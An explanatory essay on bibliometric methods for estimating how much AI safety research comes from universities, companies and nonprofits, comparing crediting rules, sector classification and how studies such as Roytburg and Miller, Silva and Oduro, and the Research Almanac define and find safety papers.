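# Bibliometric evidence on where AI safety research originates

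## How is a paper credited to a university, a company or a nonprofit?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It is done mainly at universities, nonprofits and companies, including frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general AI models. How much comes from each is of interest partly because the frontier labs build the systems that the research is about. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, is one way to measure this. Nearly every research paper lists an institution for each author, called the author's affiliation. Bibliometricians sort these institutions into sectors (university, company, nonprofit, government body) and count the papers from each sector.

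Many papers have authors from more than one sector, and there is no single correct way to credit these papers. Changing the crediting rule can halve or double a sector's share of the same set of papers.

### From affiliations to shares

An affiliation count has five steps. The researcher chooses a corpus (the set of papers to count), reads the affiliations, assigns each institution to a sector, divides the credit for each paper, and adds up the shares.

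Studies can lose papers as soon as they try to read the affiliations. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) collected about 67,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language) and had to drop 3,687 of them because authors gave no affiliation or the software garbled it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety research at five companies and six universities. It started from OpenAlex, an open database of publications, but OpenAlex held no Anthropic papers, so the study took those from Anthropic's website.

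Publishers tell authors what an affiliation should represent, but their instructions leave room for interpretation. Cambridge University Press, in *Author affiliations*, asks for the institutions where the research was "conducted and/or supported and/or approved", which could include an employer, a host and a sponsor. Nature Portfolio, whose rule the University of Edinburgh (2025) quotes in its guidance, says the primary affiliation should be the place where the author did most of the work. The University of Rochester's *Guidance on institutional affiliations in publications and research security* applies the same standard to students, postdocs and visiting scholars, even if they have since moved. So a doctoral student who finishes a project and then joins a frontier lab should still appear under the university. But these rules are for journals and universities, and much AI research comes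 out at conferences or as preprints, where it is less clear that anyone checks affiliations.

### Rules for dividing the credit

Under any-author counting, each institution on a paper gets credit for one whole paper, however few of its people took part. A sector gets the same credit if at least one author works in it. Mila (2026), an AI institute in Montreal, counted this way when it announced 82 papers at the main track of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, each with at least one Mila author. The rule measures participation, so companies could have a hand in 40% of the papers in a corpus and universities in 80%. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the common criticism that such totals add up to more than the number of papers.

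Fractional counting divides one paper's credit in proportion to the authors. For a paper with n authors, the share of sector S is

f(S) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where aᵢ is the part of author i's affiliations that lies in S: 1 if all of them do, 0 if none does, 1/2 if the author lists one institution in S and one outside it. The shares on each paper sum to 1, and a sector's total is the sum of its shares over the corpus. Strauss and colleagues apply the method to safety papers: if two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI, then OpenAI gets 0.5 of a paper. The adjustment shrinks their sample by about two-fifths, since much of the credit goes to co-authors elsewhere.

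The formula treats every author as having done the same amount of work, which is rarely true, but it is still a better guess than some alternatives. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, consider a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one author at another. Fractional counting by author gives the organisations 0.9 and 0.1. Fractional counting by organisation, which is also called "fractional", gives them 0.5 each. They acknowledge that nobody knows which split is closer to the real contributions without further information, but they think it reasonable to assume that the organisation with nine authors usually did substantially more.

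Lead attribution credits the whole paper to the institution that whoever is counting judges to have led the work, often the first author's institution. Using the first author works only where author order reflects contribution, so it is meaningless in fields that list authors alphabetically. The credit can also change completely depending on which author is treated as the lead. In a five-author example from Waltman and van Eck, the first author's organisation gets 1.00 under first-author counting, but 0.00 if the credit goes to the corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper. Fractional counting by author gives it 0.40.

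A precedence rule ranks the sectors in advance and credits the whole paper to the highest-ranked sector on its byline. If companies rank highest, a paper with twenty authors counts as a company paper even if only one of them has a company affiliation.

Three invented papers show how much the results of these rules can differ. Two each have nine university authors and one company author, with a university author listed first. The third has only authors from a single company. The two mixed papers each involve one university and one company, which matters for the row that splits credit by institution.

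| Rule | Universities | Companies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-author | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fractional, by author | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Fractional, by institution | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First author | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority of authors | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Precedence, company first | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Fractional counting by author gives universities 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8 papers and companies 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. One can honestly say that companies dominate this small field under any-author counting, or that universities lead it under first-author counting, because the methods measure different things. Any-author counting shows how many papers involved a company at all, fractional counting estimates who supplied the people, and first-author counting uses the first author's affiliation to guess who led.

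Even when a published figure is labelled with a counting method, it may be unclear which rule produced it. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) lists several distinct methods called "full" counting and several more called "fractional". *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) describes a version of full counting that gives an institution one credit for every author mention, so the university on each mixed paper above would get 9 credits instead of 1. There are also compromises between fractional and any-author counting. If two of a paper's five authors are at a university, fractional counting gives the university 0.4 credits, any-author counting gives it 1, and one modified method gives it 0.63.

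### A precedence rule in use: 100 papers from EMNLP 2022

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examines how much NLP researchers rely on models and datasets from industry. It uses a random sample of 100 papers from the 2022 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), a leading venue in the field. These are not safety papers, but the study is useful here because it reports results for the same sample under two rules.

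In the main analysis, a paper counted as industry if any author was at a company, as nonprofit if any author was at a nonprofit but none at a company, and as academic only if all its authors were at academic institutions. This gave 44 industry papers, 6 nonprofit and 50 academic. Aitken and colleagues reasoned that a single company or nonprofit author probably gives the whole team access to that institution's resources. That is a fair reason to use the rule in a study of reliance on industry, but a weaker one for saying that 44% of the papers came from industry.

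As a check, Aitken and colleagues relabelled each paper by the sector of the majority of its authors. This cut the industry count by nearly half, giving 72 academic papers, 5 nonprofit and 23 industry. (Another table in the same appendix adds up to 71, 5 and 24, so one paper was apparently counted as academic in one table and industry in the other.) They describe their findings under this rule as the same in direction but less pronounced. This seems right for their main question, which is where the models and datasets that papers cite come from.

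The choice of rule affects simple counts of output. Under the precedence rule, industry produced 16 of the papers that introduce a new dataset and academia produced 10. Under the majority rule, academia produced 16 and industry 10. Under both rules, however, industry papers in this sample are more likely than academic ones to introduce a dataset. The rates are 36% for industry and 20% for academia under the precedence rule, and 43% and 22% under the majority rule.

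The choice of counting rule matters more when more papers mix industry and other affiliations. In NLP, Bosten and Kleinberg found at least one industry author on 27.65% of the 58,687 papers they kept, and only industry authors on 2.68%. About nine in ten papers with an industry author therefore also have another kind of affiliation. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, object to the two usual shortcuts, any-author and first-author counting. Any-author counting groups a paper written wholly inside a company with a mostly academic paper on which one author has a second, corporate post. First-author counting overlooks the computing power and data that a company co-author can bring. Giziński and colleagues instead treat mixed papers as a third category, which avoids dividing credit but makes the result harder to sum up in one figure.

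### Which sector does an institution belong to?

Researchers have to decide which institutions count as companies before they can divide credit, and because there are thousands of institutions, they all automate at least part of the work. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) matched names to the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions, and added a list of words that mark an academic affiliation, such as "university", "college" and "faculty". Bosten and Kleinberg searched for brand names and corporate abbreviations such as "GmbH". Giziński and colleagues used OpenAlex's institution types.

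These choices can matter as much as the counting rule. Aitken and colleagues, drawing on *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), put the industry share of 2022 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, at 13.3%. Bosten and Kleinberg put it at 36%, using the same archive and the same rule of counting any paper with at least one industry author. The figures presumably differ because the teams identified companies differently and covered different venues, but one cannot tell from the figures how much each difference contributed.

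Classification affects nonprofits most, because many studies use only two categories. Bosten and Kleinberg group nonprofits with universities as "non-industry". Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, separated industry from non-industry with a list of terms for academic institutions and government agencies, so a nonprofit whose name contains none of those terms would seem to count as industry. This may be a small error for AI in general, but in safety research nonprofits are one of the three sectors of interest, and a two-category scheme cannot show their share separately.

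Studies also disagree on how to classify OpenAI. Jurowetzki and colleagues describe it as a nonprofit research lab, while Bosten and Kleinberg include it in their list of industry names. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial arm, so a corpus that spans several years needs a rule for when, if ever, to start counting OpenAI's papers as industry research.

Studies usually count government bodies as academic. Aitken and colleagues merged the two categories, reasoning that both serve the general public, and Giziński and colleagues merged education, government and research facilities. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) includes INRIA and RIKEN, the French and Japanese national research institutes, in its list of terms that classify a paper as academic. Under such a scheme, a paper from the UK AI Security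 Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, would add to the universities' total.

Mila is also on that list of academic terms. It is a nonprofit institute, but most of its professors hold their posts at Montreal universities, and its students earn their degrees there. An author who lists both "Mila" and "Université de Montréal" counts as wholly academic if Mila is classified as academic, but fractional counting makes that author half academic and half nonprofit if Mila is classified as a nonprofit.

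### Authors who belong to more than one place

Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper during a summer internship at a company and is back at the university when it appears. Under Nature Portfolio's rule, the company should be listed first if most of the work happened there. Jurowetzki and colleagues, who were studying researchers' careers, instead assigned each author one institution per year, the one on most of that author's papers, and broke ties by order of listing, so that internships and visits would not look like career moves. This is sensible for studying careers, but in a count of where papers come from it would credit many internship papers to the university.

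Professors who also hold a company post raise the opposite problem, because both affiliations are permanent and real. The annotators for *The Elephant in the Room* marked such people "DUAL" and left the decision to a later stage. Suppose one of a paper's ten authors is a professor who also lists a company, and the other nine list only universities. Fractional counting gives the company 0.05 of a paper, while any-author counting gives it a whole paper. Strauss and colleagues allow each author one affiliation and choose first from the eleven institutions they study, so a professor at a university outside that group who also lists Microsoft is counted only under Microsoft.

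Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million journal articles from 40 countries and found that the share of authors who list more than one institution rose from around 10% in 1996 to 16% in 2019. By then almost one article in three had such an author. About 60% of the double affiliations joined two academic institutions, which does not affect a count by sector. Bosten and Kleinberg, citing the same data, note that authors affiliated with both a university and a company were uncommon, at under 5%. These data cover journals across all of science. AI research appears largely at conferences, and the field has well-known professors with company posts, so the share with both affiliations could well be higher in AI.

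Hottenrott and colleagues also give an example of the distortion. A university has four researchers, a research institute has two and a college has three, and each researcher publishes one article. If two of the university's researchers add the institute to their bylines, the institute's count rises from two to four without any additional research, putting it ahead of the college.

Papers by fellows are hard to credit, and this matters more in AI safety than in most fields. MATS, a nonprofit programme that trains safety researchers, takes fellows full time for 10 to 12 weeks to work on a research project with a mentor, and funds some of them for a further 6 to 12 months, according to MATS's *Winter 2024* page. A fellow who is also a doctoral student may list only the university on the paper. An affiliation count then credits the paper to the university, although the nonprofit organised the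 project and the mentor may work at a third organisation. The acknowledgments sometimes name the programme. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a count of conference papers, searched the first page and the start of the acknowledgments for a fixed list of safety organisations, and still estimates that it missed around 10% of organisational affiliations.

Some authors have no institution to list. *Claiming institutional affiliations*, a discussion by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), notes that the emphasis on affiliation disadvantages independent scholars. A count by sector either puts them under "other" or omits them.

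### Three meanings of "originates"

"Research originates at a company" can mean that its authors worked there, that the company paid for it, or that the idea arose there. Affiliations measure only where the authors worked, and they do so imperfectly, as the interns and fellows show.

Funding is a separate measure from affiliation. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors (2025) identified funders mainly from the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. They note that their industry percentages are lower than those of earlier work based on affiliations, and they treat their funding data as a lower bound. We would expect a gap because company researchers have little reason to acknowledge their own employer as a funder, so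 a paper written entirely in-house can appear to have no funding.

The error can also go the other way, since a university affiliation does not rule out company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for financial ties between large technology companies and academics who work on AI, including past grants, awards and employment. Among 17 papers in *Nature* and *Science* on the ethics or social effects of AI, 59% had at least one author with such a tie, according to Giziński and colleagues. The sample is very small, and a tie at some point in a career does not mean that a company paid for a particular paper. Still, a count of bylines would miss these ties entirely. COPE's discussion raises the question of whether authors should have to state which of their listed institutions employs them and which funded the work, which a byline alone does not show.

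Establishing where an idea arose is much harder. Giziński and colleagues come closest, by tracing phrases through citations. They take a phrase from the abstracts of papers with a given kind of affiliation, find all the later papers that cite at least one of those papers, and compute the fraction that use the phrase. If two papers cite company work containing the phrase and one of them repeats it, the score is 1/2. Across some 166,000 AI papers, the overall distributions of these scores did not differ significantly between academia and large technology companies. But when they compared the same phrases across groups, a phrase was most likely to be repeated by papers citing work from large technology companies and least likely by papers citing academic work.

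This is evidence about how ideas spread, which is not quite the same as where they begin. A university group may coin a term that becomes popular only after a company paper uses it, and the company would then get the higher score. The method also picks up words that are hardly ideas, such as "paper" and "results", which were among the top phrases. A project may also have started in a conversation between a professor and a former student at a frontier lab, which leaves no citation to follow.

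## Which papers count as AI safety research?

Any rule for dividing credit must be applied to a set of papers, and for AI safety that set is hard to define. Someone studying chemistry could start with the chemistry journals, but no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). Safety papers appear alongside other work at general machine-learning conferences, on preprint servers and on company websites.

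Which papers count as AI safety research depends on the definition of safety. A broad definition includes fairness, explainability, robustness and security, as well as alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A narrow definition covers only research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI systems. A study of whether a bank's credit model treats applicants fairly counts as safety research only under the broad definition.

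Researchers can then find the papers by searching for keywords, having a trained classifier or a language model judge each abstract, picking important papers by hand, or collecting everything that selected safety organisations have published. Most studies mix these methods, and each has a typical error.

### Searching for keywords

A keyword search includes papers that use the search terms in another sense and misses AI safety papers that don't use them.

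Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), gives an idea of how many papers a search can wrongly include. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed publications, for papers with an AI term and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a word connected with the life of an AI system, but this probably excluded little, since "model", "data" and "system" all qualified. The search returned 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by snowball sampling, following citations outward from 11 influential papers.

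They then manually reviewed the abstracts and full texts, removing papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and papers that applied only to one very specific domain. This left 383 papers, or about one in seven.

The keywords still influence which papers remain after screening. The largest group of the 383 papers deals with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. Statisticians have long used "robust" in this sense, so a search for the word was bound to return many such papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue from such results that AI safety is much wider than the study of existential risk. They did check each paper for a safety motivation, so the results are not just an artefact of the search.

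### Keywords and then a language model

Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers, demos and tutorials in the published proceedings. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and kept any paper that matched at least one keyword.

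The keywords were tested on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety keywords caught 90.67% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers. But the false-positive rates were 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The hit rates are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords.

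False positives could easily come from "testing" and "validation", which are on the safety list but are common words in machine learning. Yet only about 12% of the 102,329 papers in the full run matched any keyword. This is hard to reconcile with the test unless Roytburg and Miller applied the keywords more strictly the second time, and they do not explain the difference.

The list also seems to have gaps. The appendix prints only about 80 of the 114 safety terms, and the only one of these for alignment as a subject is "AI alignment research". An abstract about "aligning" a language model would match only if it contained another listed phrase, such as "human feedback".

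Because of the false positives, Roytburg and Miller then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each matching paper as mainly about safety, ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. Their prompt describes safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust and reliable, including value alignment, robustness, interpretability, corrigibility (whether people can correct or shut down a system) and the avoidance of catastrophic risks. It excludes ordinary cybersecurity, papers that only apply AI to another field, and datasets and surveys that contribute nothing new on safety or ethics.

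The model kept 6,442 papers, a little over half of those that had matched a keyword. It kept a much larger share from some venues than from others. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) it kept 602 of 613 matching papers, but at Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which publishes much the same kind of work, it kept only 1,038 of 1,970. Even so, the papers it kept make up similar shares of all papers at the two venues, 5.7% at ICLR and 6.7% at NeurIPS.

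Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to sort the 6,442 papers. Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 3/4. They call a paper purely safety if it scores 1, purely ethics if it scores 0, and mixed if it scores in between. This gave 2,874 purely safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 purely ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed ones (9.5%).

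This seems an odd choice, because the language model had already categorized each paper from its abstract. "Purely safety" here means the paper matched no ethics keyword, which is not quite the same as being about safety alone. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so an interpretability paper that mentions transparency once is classed as mixed.

The corpus is also incomplete for 2025, its last year. In the version published in 2026, the yearly totals climb from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then drop to 1,275 in 2025. The corpus lacks the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had not yet come out in the official collections, so the drop does not mean that research declined.

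### A language model with a narrow definition

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examine whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They deliberately took a narrow definition from frontier developers' safety frameworks, because those frameworks determine which risks oblige a company to act. Their corpus contains 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of those conferences are also in Roytburg and Miller's corpus.

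They used no keywords. As they point out, "alignment" can refer to image registration, which is the matching up of two pictures, and "bias" can be statistical or social. Instead, a language model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) read every title and abstract and put each paper in one of four classes:

- ethics, meaning harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- safety, meaning work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk;
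- reliability and explainability, for narrow or deployed models;
- general machine learning.

The model was instructed to classify unclear papers as ethics or safety, because a later stage could remove papers but not restore them. This screening classified 5,202 papers as ethics and 3,172 as safety.

In the second stage, a newer version of the model reread these papers with a much longer prompt and rated the concern in each as a side note, a goal on a par with others, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The second stage could not move a paper from one class to another, so a safety paper that the screening had filed under reliability was never counted as safety.

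By this count, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Much of the increase came between 2023 (160 papers, 1.5%) and 2024 (580 papers, 4.0%). Silva and Oduro checked whether their lenient screening could have produced the trend and found that the screened and confirmed shares rose together.

But the definition may account for some of the growth. Under their rules, work on resisting attacks counts as safety if the system is a large language model and as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. A group that did the same kind of work throughout, but switched from image classifiers to chatbots in 2023, would have started producing "safety" papers that year. This does not make the trend false, since the definition is about the newer systems, but some of the increase may come from groups like this one rather than from researchers turning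 to safety from unrelated subjects.

The definition is also broader than it first appears. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, accounts for 761 of the 2,182 papers, more than a third. Silva and Oduro count it as safety research whenever it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model is a toy. Only 28 papers in total are mainly about the subjects that people tend to associate with catastrophic risk: controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

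### How far can one trust the labels?

Silva and Oduro had a second language model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples of the papers, and they report the agreement as Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of papers on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label.

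At the screening stage, the models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper. Both models rejected nearly nine papers in ten, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.89, which is still very high.

Agreement was weaker in the second stage. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, conventionally considered "moderate". Silva and Oduro explain that kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, and here 77% of the papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, is 0.79. This is a fair point, but the low kappa also seems to reflect a real difference between the models. The published figures imply that Gemma passed around nine papers in ten, so a corpus built with it would probably have been noticeably larger.

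One of the two authors then judged every paper on which the models disagreed. At the second stage, she agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the smaller count. At the screening stage, she agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, and in all 18 the study's model had kept a paper that she would have dropped. She did not check papers on which the models agreed, so she would have missed any mistakes that both models made.

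Roytburg and Miller report high agreement between their filter and two people who labelled a sample of 120 of its decisions. The two people agreed with the filter on 109 and 113 decisions (91% and 94%), with no correction for chance. Roytburg and Miller also give a kappa of 0.925 for the agreement between the two people, but this may be uncorrected too, since it is exactly 111 out of 120. The sample came from papers that had already matched a keyword, so it cannot show how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

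A kappa can also depend on how the human labels were produced. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two. At first their own scores matched the model's only weakly, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This may well have improved their scores, but the later kappas no longer measure agreement between two independent judgements.

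All these figures measure how consistently raters apply a definition, not whether the definition is right. Two studies can each have a high kappa and still disagree about most of the papers. A trained classifier, such as the one behind the Research Almanac, has the same limitation. It is trained on papers that someone has already labelled, so it reproduces that person's definition of safety, and it is likely to do worst on topics newer than its training examples.

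### Why the two studies disagree

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. They matched papers by title, venue and year, and found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from venues covered by both studies. The table shows how the screening stage classified these papers. It lists explainability separately, although Roytburg and Miller treat it as part of safety.

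| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics research. But Silva and Oduro classify only just over a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety research.

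Silva and Oduro attribute the difference to scope. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty, verification and all explainability as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most of this work under reliability. They suggest that readers who prefer the broader definition can add the reliability class to safety.

This explains only part of the disagreement. Adding the reliability class would raise the overlap from 27.3% to 58.3%, which still leaves out four in ten of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers. Silva and Oduro classified the largest group, 32.1%, as general machine learning rather than safety, ethics or reliability. They say such papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. If they are right, many false positives survived both the keywords and the language model. Their own screening may also have missed some relevant papers, since it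 used only titles and abstracts. Someone would have to read a sample of the disputed papers to find out.

The percentages in the table imply that only about 680 of the 3,172 papers Silva and Oduro screened as safety appear in Roytburg and Miller's corpus. This is another sign that the narrower definition does not fit entirely within the wider one, since nearly all of the papers should appear if it did. Much of this gap must come from the missing 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, because most of the confirmed safety papers appeared in 2025. Imperfect title matching would account for some more. The keywords probably missed some papers too, but the published figures do not show how many.

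### Four borderline papers

The table shows the effect of a definition by classifying four typical papers under the broad definition and under the written instructions that each study gave its language model.

| Paper | Broad definition | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit of a hiring tool | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Method for interpreting a language model | Safety | Safety | Safety |
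| Attack on an image classifier | Safety | Safety | Reliability |
| Jailbreak of a chatbot | Safety | Safety | Safety |

Both studies clearly class the fairness audit as ethics, and Roytburg and Miller's prompt uses gender bias in hiring algorithms as its example of an ethics paper. Their safety category is therefore narrower than the broad definition used here, which corresponds more closely to all 6,442 of their papers. Silva and Oduro count a paper on social bias in language models as safety if it treats the bias mainly as a problem of frontier-model safety, for example by testing guardrails. Two papers that measure the same racial bias in the same chatbot could therefore be classified differently because their abstracts present the work differently. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition itself makes research on race partly an ethics subject, and they base their main argument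 on other measures.

Silva and Oduro classify interpretability papers by purpose. They count a paper as safety if it explains how language models store facts, as reliability if it highlights which pixels led a narrow vision model to its answer, and as ethics if it explains a loan refusal to the applicant. The purpose hardly matters under Roytburg and Miller's method, because their list of safety keywords includes both "interpretability" and "explainability".

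The two studies differ most plainly over attacks on image classifiers, in which someone alters a picture very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Roytburg and Miller's prompt includes robustness to these attacks in safety, and the 2025 review lists "adversarial attacks" among its eight types of risk. Silva and Oduro count work on attacks as safety research only when the target is a language model or an AI agent. Either choice is defensible, because the techniques are often similar to those used on language models and agents, but a misread photograph is very different from the dangers that the narrow definition covers. Roytburg and Miller's corpus might still omit a paper of this kind, since an abstract that mentions only "adversarial examples" matches none of the safety keywords they publish.

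A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Both studies count jailbreak research as safety, but even this classification depends on how researchers build the corpus. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study compares a safety corpus with an ethics corpus made up of all 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences. Some of those papers are about jailbreaking, and they count as ethics because of where they appeared.

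### Choosing papers by hand or by organisation

A hand-picked canon avoids most of these problems because an expert decides which papers matter. But experts typically pick papers they know, so a canon is likely to favour famous papers, older papers and papers by people in the expert's own circle. Canons are also usually small. The one discussed later in connection with co-authorship has 200 papers. Canons also influence larger corpora indirectly. The 2025 review started its snowball sample from 11 well-known papers, and Roytburg and Miller took their keywords from surveys that someone had chosen as representative.

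Much safety research never reaches a journal or conference, so in 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from a list of safety organisations. They began with the peer-reviewed papers from their earlier review and added papers by 35 research labs and by individual researchers. They took the names from previous surveys and applied the same inclusion criteria as before. The resulting safety corpus contained 1,780 papers. If they started with the 383 papers of the earlier review, nearly four-fifths of the corpus came from these additions.

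The list in their supplement has 35 entries, including one for a series of NeurIPS workshops and one for individual researchers. It also includes companies (Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research, Meta and OpenAI), nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the UK AI Security Institute. It omits Microsoft, Amazon and most of the university departments where people study robustness or interpretability. Papers from those places could be included only if they appeared in the original database search or at one of the workshops, or if they had an author among the listed researchers.

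This method is reasonable for Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's purpose, which was to compare the subjects that safety and ethics researchers write about. A corpus without preprints would have missed a lot. But using the same corpus to find out who does safety research would be circular, because the answer would depend on whom they had put on the list.

Where we look for papers can change the share that comes from companies, even when the research itself is the same. Suppose a keyword search finds 100 safety papers, 20 of them from companies. To catch unpublished work, we then add 60 papers from the websites of well-known company labs and 40 from nonprofits. The companies' share of the corpus rises from 20% to 40% (80 of 200 papers). If we had used the websites of university departments instead, the companies' share would have fallen.

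Applying strict criteria to each paper does not remove the circularity, because the criteria only filter out irrelevant papers from the listed organisations. Relevant papers from other organisations are still missed. The figures from Strauss and colleagues have the same limitation. They can be used to compare the eleven institutions in that study with one another, but not to estimate what share of all safety research any of them produced.

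## Which institutions publish the most under a broad definition?

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a classifier to find AI safety articles in a very large database of publications, so it can rank institutions without choosing them in advance. It publishes the results in its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research statistics. The current tables, on the Observatory's *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University has the most AI safety articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). Google has the most of any company (363) and ranks seventh overall.

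Google ranked first in the previous edition, so these ranks are somewhat uncertain. Even an accurate ranking would not show what share of the research comes from companies.

### How the Almanac finds safety articles

The Almanac uses a corpus of more than 280 million articles. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the corpus merges The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and the preprint server arXiv. Only articles with an English title or abstract can count as safety research, which leaves out work published solely in Chinese.

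The definition of safety is deliberately broad and includes user training and the ways people work with AI systems. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

To build the classifier, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern safety and labelled each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, and trained a model on the labels the rules produced. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. If about a third of the articles were relevant, chance alone would produce about 56% agreement, so Cohen's kappa would be only slightly above 0.4.

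In testing, the classifier had a precision of 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it flagged were not about safety. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles. At these rates, the two errors would nearly cancel out in the total. Of 45,000 flagged articles, roughly 33,000 would be about safety, and the classifier would have missed another 8,000.

But these rates may not hold for the whole corpus. The published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2–3% of AI articles generally. When relevant articles are this rare, even a low rate of false positives can produce more irrelevant articles than relevant ones. But an ordinary AI article is probably easier to rule out than one that staff had picked because it might concern safety, so the true precision could be higher or lower than 73%.

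### Three sets of results

The Emerging Technology Observatory's 2024 analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022. The 2025 edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, moved the window forward by a year and found about 45,000 safety articles, about 2% of all AI research. These articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles generally.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the Almanac began covering 2019–2024 in 2026. The announcement does not include a new analysis of safety, but the tables allow a comparison. "Highly cited" means the 10% of safety articles with the most citations in each publication year. The current total of 56,000 is an estimate based on the US count and the US share.

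| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | Current tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| With a US author | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With a Chinese author | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Highly cited, with a US author | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Highly cited, with a Chinese author | 20% | 18% | 16% |
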